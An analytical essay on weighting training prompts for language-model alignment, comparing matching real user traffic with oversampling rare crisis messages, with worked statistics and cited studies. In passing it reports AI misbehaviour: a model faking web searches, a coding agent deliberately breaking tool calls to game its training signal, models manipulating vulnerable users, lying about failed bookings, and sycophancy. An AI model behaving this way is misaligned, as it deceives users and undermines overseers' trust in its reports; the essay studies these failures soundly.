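Weighting the crisis messages down reduces the effective sample size by about a tenth, whereas weighting them up reduces it by 95%. The loss from weighting down is small because the 1,000 crisis messages hardly count and nearly all the weight falls on the other 9,000 examples. A developer who is unsure of the target should therefore collect more of the rare prompts than any likely target calls for and decide on the weights later. If the developer later chooses a target that is one-third crisis messages, the collection with 1,000 of them has an effective sample size of about 6,200, compared with 45 for the collection with five.

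Survey statisticians face the same problem when they weight respondents to match a population. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for this purpose, describes Kish's standard version of the measure and notes that it assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. In alignment data they probably are correlated, since developers give crisis messages large weights partly because models handle them differently from recipe requests.

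The figure of 480 overstates how much the data show about crisis messages. It describes an average quantity, and all the evidence about crisis messages still comes from five people. If the model handles one crisis message in five badly, there is about a 33% chance that none of the five reveals it. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula because it depends only on the weights, not on what the analyst wants to estimate. In the paper's example of a rare event, the samples come straight from the target, so all the weights are equal and the effective sample size always equals the number of samples. Yet the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. A random draw of 10,000 prompts from the logs has the same problem, since its effective sample size is 10,000 but it contains only five crisis messages.

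The measure also doesn't account for duplicates. A developer could draw a new set of 10,000 examples from the weighted data, so that each of the five crisis messages appears about 200 times. Every example then has equal weight and the formula returns 10,000, although the new set contains no new information about people in crisis. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula would return the full number even if every example were a copy of the same one.

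A common compromise is to make the weights less extreme. Kimura and Hino describe raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but improves stability. With a power of one half, the weight of 200 falls to about 14 and the effective sample size rises from 480 to about 9,130. But the crisis messages then carry only 0.7% of the total weight, rather than the 10% the developer wanted. Capping the weights by mixing some of the target into the denominator has a similar effect, and neither method adds the crisis data that the sample lacks.

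The same weights are useful in testing. A developer who has oversampled crisis messages can weight the test results to estimate the model's average performance in real use, and can use the same data to measure its performance on crisis messages separately. Kimura and Hino show that weighted cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held out of its training data, gives an almost unbiased estimate of the model's error in principle. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which several weighted estimates were consistently lower than the true error, so a weighted test score may overstate how well the model performs.

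### Adding stakes to the target

So far the target shares have been given. Stakes are one way to arrive at them. In the toy case with one shared caution setting $t$, each recipe loses $t^2$ and each crisis message loses $(1-t)^2$. Let $q$ be the crisis share of real use, and let an error on a crisis message cost $c$ times as much as an error of the same size on a recipe. The average cost is

$$L(t) = (1-q)\,t^2 + c\,q\,(1-t)^2$$

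and its slope is zero at

$$t^* = \frac{c\,q}{1-q+c\,q}$$

The stakes-weighted share of a kind of prompt is its frequency times its stakes, divided by the total of that product over all kinds. If crisis messages have frequency $q$ = 0.0005 and stakes $c$ = 1,000, and all other messages have stakes of 1, the crisis share is 0.5/1.4995, or 0.33. When every message counts equally, the best setting equals the crisis share of the training mix, so a developer who trains on one-third crisis messages ends up at the same setting as one who keeps the natural mix and multiplies the crisis losses by 1,000.

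| Cost of a crisis error | Best setting, and equivalent training share | Loss on each recipe | Loss on each crisis message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | nearly 0 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The training share for crisis messages is very sensitive to how severe an error is judged to be. Two people who agree on everything except whether a bad crisis reply is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as a bad recipe will want shares of 5% and 83%. When $q$ is small, the share depends almost entirely on the product $cq$, so doubling the estimated number of crisis messages changes it about as much as doubling the severity of an error. Severity has to be estimated from evidence about actual harm, because the formula doesn't provide it.

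The table is also based on the worst case for the recipes, in which the model must apply the same caution to every message. If the model can tell the two kinds of message apart, the best settings are 0 and 1 whatever the stakes, which affect only how much effort the developer should put into reaching those settings.

Even then, the stakes matter when collecting data. Elvira and colleagues restate a classic result that the most efficient way to estimate an average is to sample each case in proportion to its probability times the size of the quantity being averaged. Suppose a developer wants to measure the total harm from a model's errors, and the model fails equally often on recipe requests and messages from people in crisis. If the harm of a crisis error is set at 1,000, about a third of the test prompts should come from people in crisis. A test set that follows real use would consist almost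 entirely of recipe requests and give a very imprecise estimate of the total harm.

### Why weights in the loss can fade

Changing the weights doesn't always change the model. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the ratio had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs. On a given test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each weighted model's answer was a majority vote over nine runs, but they provide little evidence that the weights mattered.

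The reason lies in the loss. Classifiers usually train on a logistic loss, which for a correctly classified example is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model gets it right. A weight of 256 turns this into

$$256\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-5.5)}$$

so the weight acts like a fixed deduction of 5.5 from the margin. If a gain in one class's margin costs the other class an equal amount, training settles when the heavier class is ahead by 5.5. When margins are around 5, that is a large difference. But a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling all its margins up, and once they reach 500, a lead of 5.5 is about 1%.

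Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for simple linear models. If the model can separate the training examples perfectly, the weights affect how fast it approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If it can't, the weights do determine the solution.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem came from the logistic loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the loss's tail with one that shrinks more slowly, such as $1/m$ for margin $m$. In the same two-class trade-off, a weight of 256 then gives the heavier class 16 times the margin of the other, however long training lasts. In image experiments, the weighted new loss beat the weighted standard loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Their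 theory also suggests that the textbook weight is too small for the new loss. When one class was ten times as common as the other in their analysis, the appropriate weight on the rarer class was about a thousand.

Preference training uses the kind of loss under which the effect of importance weights fades as training continues. Both the Bradley-Terry reward model and DPO minimise $-\log\sigma(m)$, with $m$ a gap in reward or in log-probabilities, so a weight of 200 on a crisis comparison amounts to a shift of 5.3 in that gap. Disagreement among judges is one of several things that should help keep the effect from fading entirely. A gap of 5.3 corresponds to 99.5% confidence in the recorded choice, and judges disagree too often for a well-calibrated reward model to assign that much confidence to most pairs. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a large network can memorise wrong labels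 as easily as right ones. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their labels, and the effect of the weights still faded.

Short training runs probably help preserve the effect of importance weights. Byrd and Lipton repeated their test with BERT, an early language model, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with extreme weights the model took over 100 passes to settle. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. So a developer who gives crisis comparisons extra weight and makes a few passes will most likely see a difference. The size of that difference will depend on when training stops and how strong the penalty is, and these settings are a poor way to express a judgement about how much people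 in crisis matter. None of these experiments trained a chatbot on preferences, but a developer could test this directly at little expense by training with several weights and saving the model at intervals.

In the reinforcement learning stage, however, margins don't grow without limit, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model gives the objective a finite best policy.

### Resampling, loss weights and worst-group training

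Resampling crisis messages and weighting them in the loss have the same average effect, but the individual training steps are very different. Suppose each step uses a batch of 256 prompts from data that contain five crisis messages in 10,000, and the developer wants them to count for 10%. With loss weights, about 88% of batches contain no crisis message, and in a batch that contains one, that message carries nearly half of the total weight. Resampling puts about 26 crisis messages in every batch, which makes the steps smoother. It also avoids a problem with loss weights, where the cap on step size that many training runs use would shrink the steps from the few batches that contain crisis messages.

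However, resampling doesn't prevent fading. Wang and colleagues note that repeating examples doesn't move the final boundary, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how many copies there are. Byrd and Lipton did find a lasting effect when they removed examples of one class, and weights in the loss failed to undo it. Removing examples changes which cases the network trains on. But it is a very wasteful way to raise the share of crisis messages, because to make five messages 10% of the data, a developer would have to discard all but 45 of the other 9,995.

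Worst-group training does without fixed weights. The developer divides the prompts into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

In the toy case this means making the larger of $t^2$ and $(1-t)^2$ as small as possible, so $t$ is 0.5 whether crisis messages are half of real use or one in a million. If the developer also multiplies crisis losses by 1,000, $t$ rises to 0.97, compared with 0.33 when losses are also weighted by frequency. Worst-group training is therefore also a choice of target, and an extreme one. It suits a developer who thinks every group has an equal claim to good service, however small the group, but not one who wants to minimise total harm, because it would allow very large losses on millions of recipes for a small gain on a few messages.

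Distributionally robust training is a softer version. It prepares for the worst mix within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of the training mix $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P\,\|\,P_0)\,\le\,\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) develop preference training of this kind with three measures of distance. One of them, the chi-squared divergence, equals the variance of the importance weights, so the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n/(1+\varepsilon)$ for a mix at distance $\varepsilon$. Moving crisis messages from 0.05% to 10% is a distance of 19.8. A developer who wants protection against every mix that far away must therefore accept that 10,000 examples may be only as informative as 480.

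Sahu and Wells report that their method beat both ordinary and earlier robust methods on mixtures of preferences absent from training. However, they focus mainly on changes in what people prefer, not in how often people send each kind of prompt. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, treat these two kinds of change separately. Their version of DPO guards against shifts between groups, between prompts and between preferences, and the developer sets a distance for each. At the group level, it gives more weight to the groups doing worst.

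Both kinds of robust training have two practical weaknesses. A high loss can come from a neglected situation or a wrong label, and these methods give more weight to both, so a developer who uses them needs cleaner data than usual. The effect of the weights also fades, as it does with other weights in a loss. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in which worst-group training of large networks needed strong regularisation before reweighting had the desired effect. When the training relies on groups, its guarantee also doesn't cover a person in crisis whom nobody has placed in a group.

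### Weighting prompts by difficulty

In recent work on reinforcement learning, researchers weight prompts by how often the model succeeds at them. Most of this work uses mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, but it shows what extra weight on hard prompts can achieve.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compare how much each prompt influences the model during training. Under plain reward maximisation, a prompt with pass rate $p$ has influence $p(1-p)$, because the algorithm learns by comparing successes with failures and needs both. A prompt with a 1% pass rate therefore has about 25 times less influence than one at 50%. GRPO gives the 1% prompt five times the weight of the 50% prompt, which still leaves it with only a fifth of the influence. One of the paper's new weightings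 makes the influence $1-p$, so the 1% prompt has about twice the influence of the 50% prompt. This weighting also lets the model learn from prompts where every sampled response fails, which GRPO ignores.

Their results depend on where the model starts:

| Model and task | Pass rate before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base, arithmetic puzzles | 0.025 | about 0.80 with extra weight on hard prompts, 0.74 without |
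| Llama 3.1 8B base, school mathematics | 0.013 | slightly better with extra weight |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct, competition mathematics | 0.38 | 0.53 to 0.56 under every weighting |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, competition mathematics | between 0.3 and 0.4 | no clear difference |

The first two models had not been fine-tuned for the task beforehand, and the last two had. On the arithmetic puzzles, all the methods did about equally well until the pass rate reached 0.74. Many prompts still had very low pass rates at that point, and only the methods that gave hard prompts extra weight kept improving. After fine-tuning, few of the competition problems had such low pass rates, so the extra weight helped little, though it did no harm.

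The theory in the same paper fits this pattern. GRPO's weighting raises the pass rate fastest per update. When successes are rare, the weighting that raises it fastest per response generated is proportional to $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which strongly favours hard prompts.

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to chatbots after fine-tuning, so the last two rows are closer to their situation. These rows suggest that giving extra weight to everything difficult will rarely help. But a model that does well overall could still have a very low pass rate on a particular kind of crisis message, and the first two rows would be the better guide for those messages. A developer can check by measuring the pass rate on them.

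Sun and colleagues, whose CurveRL method also weights prompts by pass rate, use a prompt's rank among recent prompts instead of the rate itself. The weight is the density of recent prompts at the same pass rate, divided by the share at that rate or below. When nearly every prompt is hard, this still separates those just within reach from the rest. They trained two small Qwen3 models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and compared CurveRL with GRPO and with MaxRL, which uses a weight of $1/p$. These are average scores on five sets of problems:

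| | One attempt, 1.7B model | 64 attempts, 1.7B model | One attempt, 4B model | 64 attempts, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

CurveRL has a clear lead when a problem counts as solved if any of 64 attempts is right, but with one attempt it beats MaxRL by at most 0.3 points. The single-attempt results are the relevant ones because someone in crisis reads one reply. CurveRL also gives no weight to any prompt on which all eight sampled responses fail, although Heckel and colleagues found that leaving such prompts out made their own method worse.

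Sun and colleagues argue that the best weighting depends on the designer's choice of utility, a rule for how much an improvement on each prompt is worth. A prompt's best weight is the rate at which utility rises with its pass rate. If utility is the average pass rate with each prompt multiplied by its stakes, the weight is the stakes. CurveRL's utility favours hard prompts whatever their subject. It would give more weight to a mathematics puzzle that the model usually fails than to an equally common kind of crisis message that it answers well four times in five, even though one in five people sending such messages would get a bad reply.

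## The argument for matching what users ask

The case for prompt matching starts from the idea that a tool should do well at the jobs people give it. The argument has three premises.

1. A model should be good where people use it.
2. Real queries are the best evidence of where that is.
3. A mix that the developer picks by hand contains the developer's blind spots, and it costs performance on common requests.

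The conclusion is that the mix of training prompts should match what users actually ask. It does not specify who should judge the responses. This matters when weighing the evidence, because several well-known failures of "giving users what they want" came from rewarding users' reactions.

### Whether frequency is the right measure

The obvious objection to the first premise is that counting messages ignores how much each one matters. A model that writes excellent recipes and mishandles a third of crisis messages would do very well on average over real use, but few people would call it good.

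Supporters can reasonably reply that any target that weights prompts by stakes also includes frequency, which is the factor people can check. Two developers who disagree about how many crisis messages arrive can count them, but they can't use logs to settle how much worse a bad crisis reply is than a bad recipe. So a developer who is free to adjust the stakes estimates can justify almost any mix.

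But this only supports counting as a discipline. Counting every message equally still gives each one a weight of 1, which is surely wrong for a message from a suicidal user. The first premise therefore holds as one requirement among several, but it doesn't determine how much each use should count.

Training on a population's prompts seems to help a model serve that population. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere on about 166,000 examples each, varying only the share that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

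| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30 percentage points of Arena data raised the win rate by 19 points and the next 40 raised it by only 7, so most of the benefit came well before the training data resembled the test. Each mix was run only once. The Arena examples presumably also came with their own answers, so some of the gain may reflect the style of those answers more than the choice of prompts.

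The researchers treat the gain as overfitting to a leaderboard. For a developer whose customers were Arena visitors, the gain would be the goal. But a developer who matches users is always matching a particular group of them, and Arena visitors are an odd sample of humanity. They lean towards software developers, and one released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

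### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

The best evidence for the second premise comes from Deployment Simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took recent conversations with the previous model, cut them off after randomly chosen user messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the team graded real traffic the same way to test the forecast.

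The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The team compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The other was a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
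|---|---|---|
| Right direction, disallowed content that changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%), hard prompts |
| Right direction, all disallowed content | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27, hard prompts |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9, hard prompts |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, all categories | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20, naive forecast |
| Closer forecast for GPT-5.4, categories that changed at least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11, naive forecast |

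The 92% and 54% come from only 13 cases. Three of the six misses with the hard prompts concern extremist content. No model produced a violation on the hard prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, a much smaller lead.

The simulation had no overall advantage over the naive forecast of "no change". It was closer for 11 of 20 categories, but its average error on the preregistered measure was no lower. It did better on the categories that changed most, but this is less impressive than it looks. A forecast of "no change" will do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

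The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The naive forecast, 11 per 100,000, was too low by a factor of about three.

These errors mostly don't count against the second premise, because unrepresentative prompts weren't their main cause. The team ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from GPT-5.4's release and on prompts from GPT-5.2's, keeping everything else the same. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The bigger errors came from the simulated surroundings, probably because the team's software for generating replies differed from the software that served real users. So for these two neighbouring releases, the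 old queries were a good guide to the new ones.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with the public WildChat collection, whose conversations were by then two to three years old. Across all the categories, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. WildChat contains very little agentic work (long tasks that use tools), and in the six categories the researchers tied to such work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few very large misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold.

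Random sampling also misses rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues, who built the method, suggest sampling risky conversations more often than they naturally occur and then correcting for the bias, which amounts to importance weighting.

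### From measuring models to training them

Deployment Simulation measures models and doesn't train them, so it provides no direct evidence that training on natural proportions makes a better model than training on a chosen mix. An accurate estimate of average behaviour in real use has to give each kind of prompt its real share, but training data doesn't, as the toy case with separate settings showed.

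The forecasts may even be a reason to depart from natural proportions. Suppose a developer learns that a model hacks its calculator in 35 of every 100,000 replies. A training set of 100,000 randomly drawn prompts would offer only about 35 chances to correct this behavior, so it would be sensible for the developer to look for more prompts that trigger it.

The case for using real conversations as raw material does carry over to training. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the transcripts from conventional evaluations. If a model can tell an invented crisis message from a real one that easily, training on invented messages might teach it to reply carefully only when a message looks invented. The study didn't test this, but the possibility gives a developer who wants many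 more crisis messages a reason to look for real ones first, and to copy their form closely when there aren't enough.

OpenAI has kept both kinds of test. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it still reports results on deliberately difficult prompts and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it also ran a simulation across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

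### Blind spots in a hand-picked mix

Calculator hacking also supports the third premise. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it in advance. The Deployment Simulation team later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, but the mechanism is credible because a random sample includes things that nobody thought to look for.

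The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 revealed a similar weakness in hand-picked tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good and that none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. A count of the logs could have shown how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company admits it had not fully recognised.

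Logs also omit some of what users ask, however. The Deployment Simulation sample left out business accounts, traffic from outside software, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People in crisis seem more likely to open a Temporary Chat than people asking for a recipe, so a training mix that copies the usable logs may underrepresent crisis messages.

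Supporters can answer that these gaps are at least known, whereas nobody can list what a hand-picked mix has left out. That seems right, and it is a good reason to start from the logs. But a careful developer who knows about the gaps has to use judgement to correct the logs, which is already a small departure from pure matching.

The claim that a chosen mix hurts performance on common requests is weaker. With a fixed amount of training, extra crisis prompts displace recipes. If the developer can add them without removing anything, experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that performance on recipes will mostly not suffer unless the two kinds of prompt resemble each other. The amount of training was fixed in the Arena experiment, and the copy trained without Arena data did badly on Arena prompts, but a 30% share recovered most of the loss. This is a reason to keep plenty of ordinary requests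 in the mix, but it gives little reason to keep their share at 99.95%.

### Users' reactions as the judge

Meta has run the clearest live experiment on training with users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, which users leave on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn one. So even a system built to follow users' reactions relied on oversampling. At the original rate, a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

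The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The separate rewards for helpfulness and safety had the same weights in all three versions, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
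| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% is a rise from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also learned to say goodbye, because people tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The reward model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals and was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

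None of this tests the effect of changing the proportions of prompts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so weighting hearts more heavily may also have given prompts from real use more influence. But the goodbyes came from rewarding hearts, since competent judges comparing replies to the same prompts would have had no reason to reward a farewell in the middle of a conversation.

The GPT-4o update failed in the same way. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. Those users had asked whatever they wanted, so their prompts were about as representative as prompts can be.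 Better matching would not have helped, but relying more on the experts' judgement might have.

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest that the problem isn't limited to ChatGPT. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by agreeing that relatives and the police are conspiring against the user. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. The raters were self-selected, and a risky conversation may not have harmed anyone. But a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that most need correcting.

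An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

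In the terms of the toy case, the model had separate settings for the two groups, and the reward for one of them was wrong. Changing the proportions can't fix that unless it removes the vulnerable users altogether. The team tried something similar by drawing up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets. The model's scores on safety benchmarks improved, but the harmful behaviour declined only a little. Letting another model veto harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

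The 2% result is therefore evidence only against verdict matching, and it somewhat supports prompt matching as a way to find faults. The damaged model looked normal on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, which would not be expected to include people like the vulnerable minority. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from such a population would include about 2,000 with vulnerable users, plenty for a grader who knew what to look for. However, the study had no real users, and the researchers' prompts determined who would reward bad advice.

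Users' reactions are probably a better training signal when users can soon see whether the answer was right. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use and releases a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. In a live comparison, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

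Composer still found loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples with a broken tool call, so the agent learned to break one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers spotted and fixed both problems. It helped that programmers usually find out within an hour or so whether code works, whereas a person who confronts their sister with a chatbot's encouragement may never connect the advice with the outcome. Cursor used real prompts and real verdicts together, so we can't tell from its gains how much each contributed.

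### People who never ask

Prompt matching takes account only of the people who write prompts, but a model's answers also affect others, such as the other party in a quarrel. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what a third person thought or felt. In some conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave after hearing only one side of the story.

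The partner does appear in the prompts, however. A random sample of the logs contains quarrels in proportion to their number, and each one involves the absent person. But the partner has no say in how replies are judged. A user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side, and the partner can't rate it. Judges instructed to consider the absent person could correct this without changing the mix of prompts. For people whom users talk about, the objection again applies to verdict matching.

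It does apply to prompt matching when the people affected don't appear in the logs. Someone who loses their savings to a convincing fraudulent letter is harmed by a request that the fraudster sent, and such requests may be one in a million. People without internet access send no prompts at all. A developer can take account of these people by giving extra weight to prompts whose answers could harm someone other than the user, but it can't derive that weight from query counts.

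### Use that changes with the model

Matching also assumes a stable query distribution, but what people ask depends partly on the model, because they tend to ask it for things it does well. Suppose 1,000 people a week try a chatbot with a personal crisis. Those who get a good first reply send four more messages, and the rest never come back. The logs will contain 1,800 crisis messages if 20% of the first replies are good, and 4,200 if 80% are. A developer who matches the logs of the weaker model is training for less than half of the crisis use that a better model would attract. If the small share of crisis data keeps the model weak, the next set of logs will seem to confirm that few people want this kind of help.

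Changes in the languages of Chatbot Arena prompts fit this pattern. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, around the time the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The timing of the Chinese peak could be a coincidence, but a training mix based on any one of these months would have been out of date within a year.

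User ratings of Claude are just as hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed, and they suggest that a new model may affect who uses it and who rates it.

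Supporters can reply that the remedy is fresh data, which is convincing when change is gradual. In the Deployment Simulation study, the change in prompts between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 led to errors of at most about 2.5-fold, and the team thinks that using only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling from a longer period. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves even less time for usage to change.

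Fresh data can't help with uses that don't exist yet. In the Deployment Simulation paper, Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do, and the WildChat forecasts' failures on agentic use suggest how large the errors could be after such a jump. A developer about to give a chatbot control of a web browser for the first time has no logs of people using it that way, so somebody has to invent the first training prompts, which will reflect whatever blind spots that person has.

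## The argument for oversampling rare, high-stakes situations

When a developer invents prompts for a use that has no logs, the training mix already departs from what users ask. People who favour oversampling would depart from it for existing uses too, wherever a situation is rare and a bad answer could do serious harm. They make three claims:

- A kind of situation matters in proportion to its frequency times its stakes.
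- A proportional sample contains too few weighty cases for a model to learn from.
- Good behaviour learned on common requests doesn't reliably carry over to weighty ones.

If all of this is true, rare, high-stakes situations should make up a much larger share of the training data than of real use.

### Frequency times stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when a developer doesn't need to anticipate tricky cases. A setting is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then train on decisions as they arise, because early mistakes do little harm and retraining corrects them.

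In such a setting, Christiano wants the model to lose at most roughly $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions compared with a well-aligned one, where $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from a single decision and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the results. This bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. But the bound is also proportional to $\rho$, so it is only reassuring if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake.

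Recipes fit this description well. If a cook complains about a bad recipe, the developer can retrain the model so that later cooks do better. But retraining can't help someone who has died after a bad reply in a crisis. Christiano was thinking of larger disasters, such as AI systems seizing resources from humans, and one bad crisis reply is small beside everything a chatbot does in a year. So the condition explains why an average can mislead when harm is irreversible, but it doesn't settle how much weight a crisis message deserves.

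OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. By a rough calculation, these messages matter as much as all others combined if a bad reply to one is about 2,000 times as bad as a bad recipe. Suppose a bad recipe wastes 20 minutes. Two thousand of them waste about 28 days, and a person who dies forty years early loses about 500 times as much. Crisis messages would therefore matter as much as all others combined if roughly one bad crisis reply in 500 led to such a death. If the rate were one in 10,000, crisis messages should still get about 5% of the total weight, a hundred times their share of messages.

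Nobody has measured that rate, and lost time is a crude measure of what is bad about a death. But the claim doesn't depend on an extreme view of the stakes. It also doesn't address whether more data would help. To judge that, a developer has to know how often the model answers these messages badly and how many of those bad answers extra examples would prevent.

### Fifty messages in 100,000

OpenAI's estimates make the shortage in a random sample easy to work out:

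| Signs in the message | Share of messages | Expected in 100,000 messages | Messages needed for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 50 | 2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 30 | 3.3 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 10 | 10 million |

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare messages can change the figures considerably.

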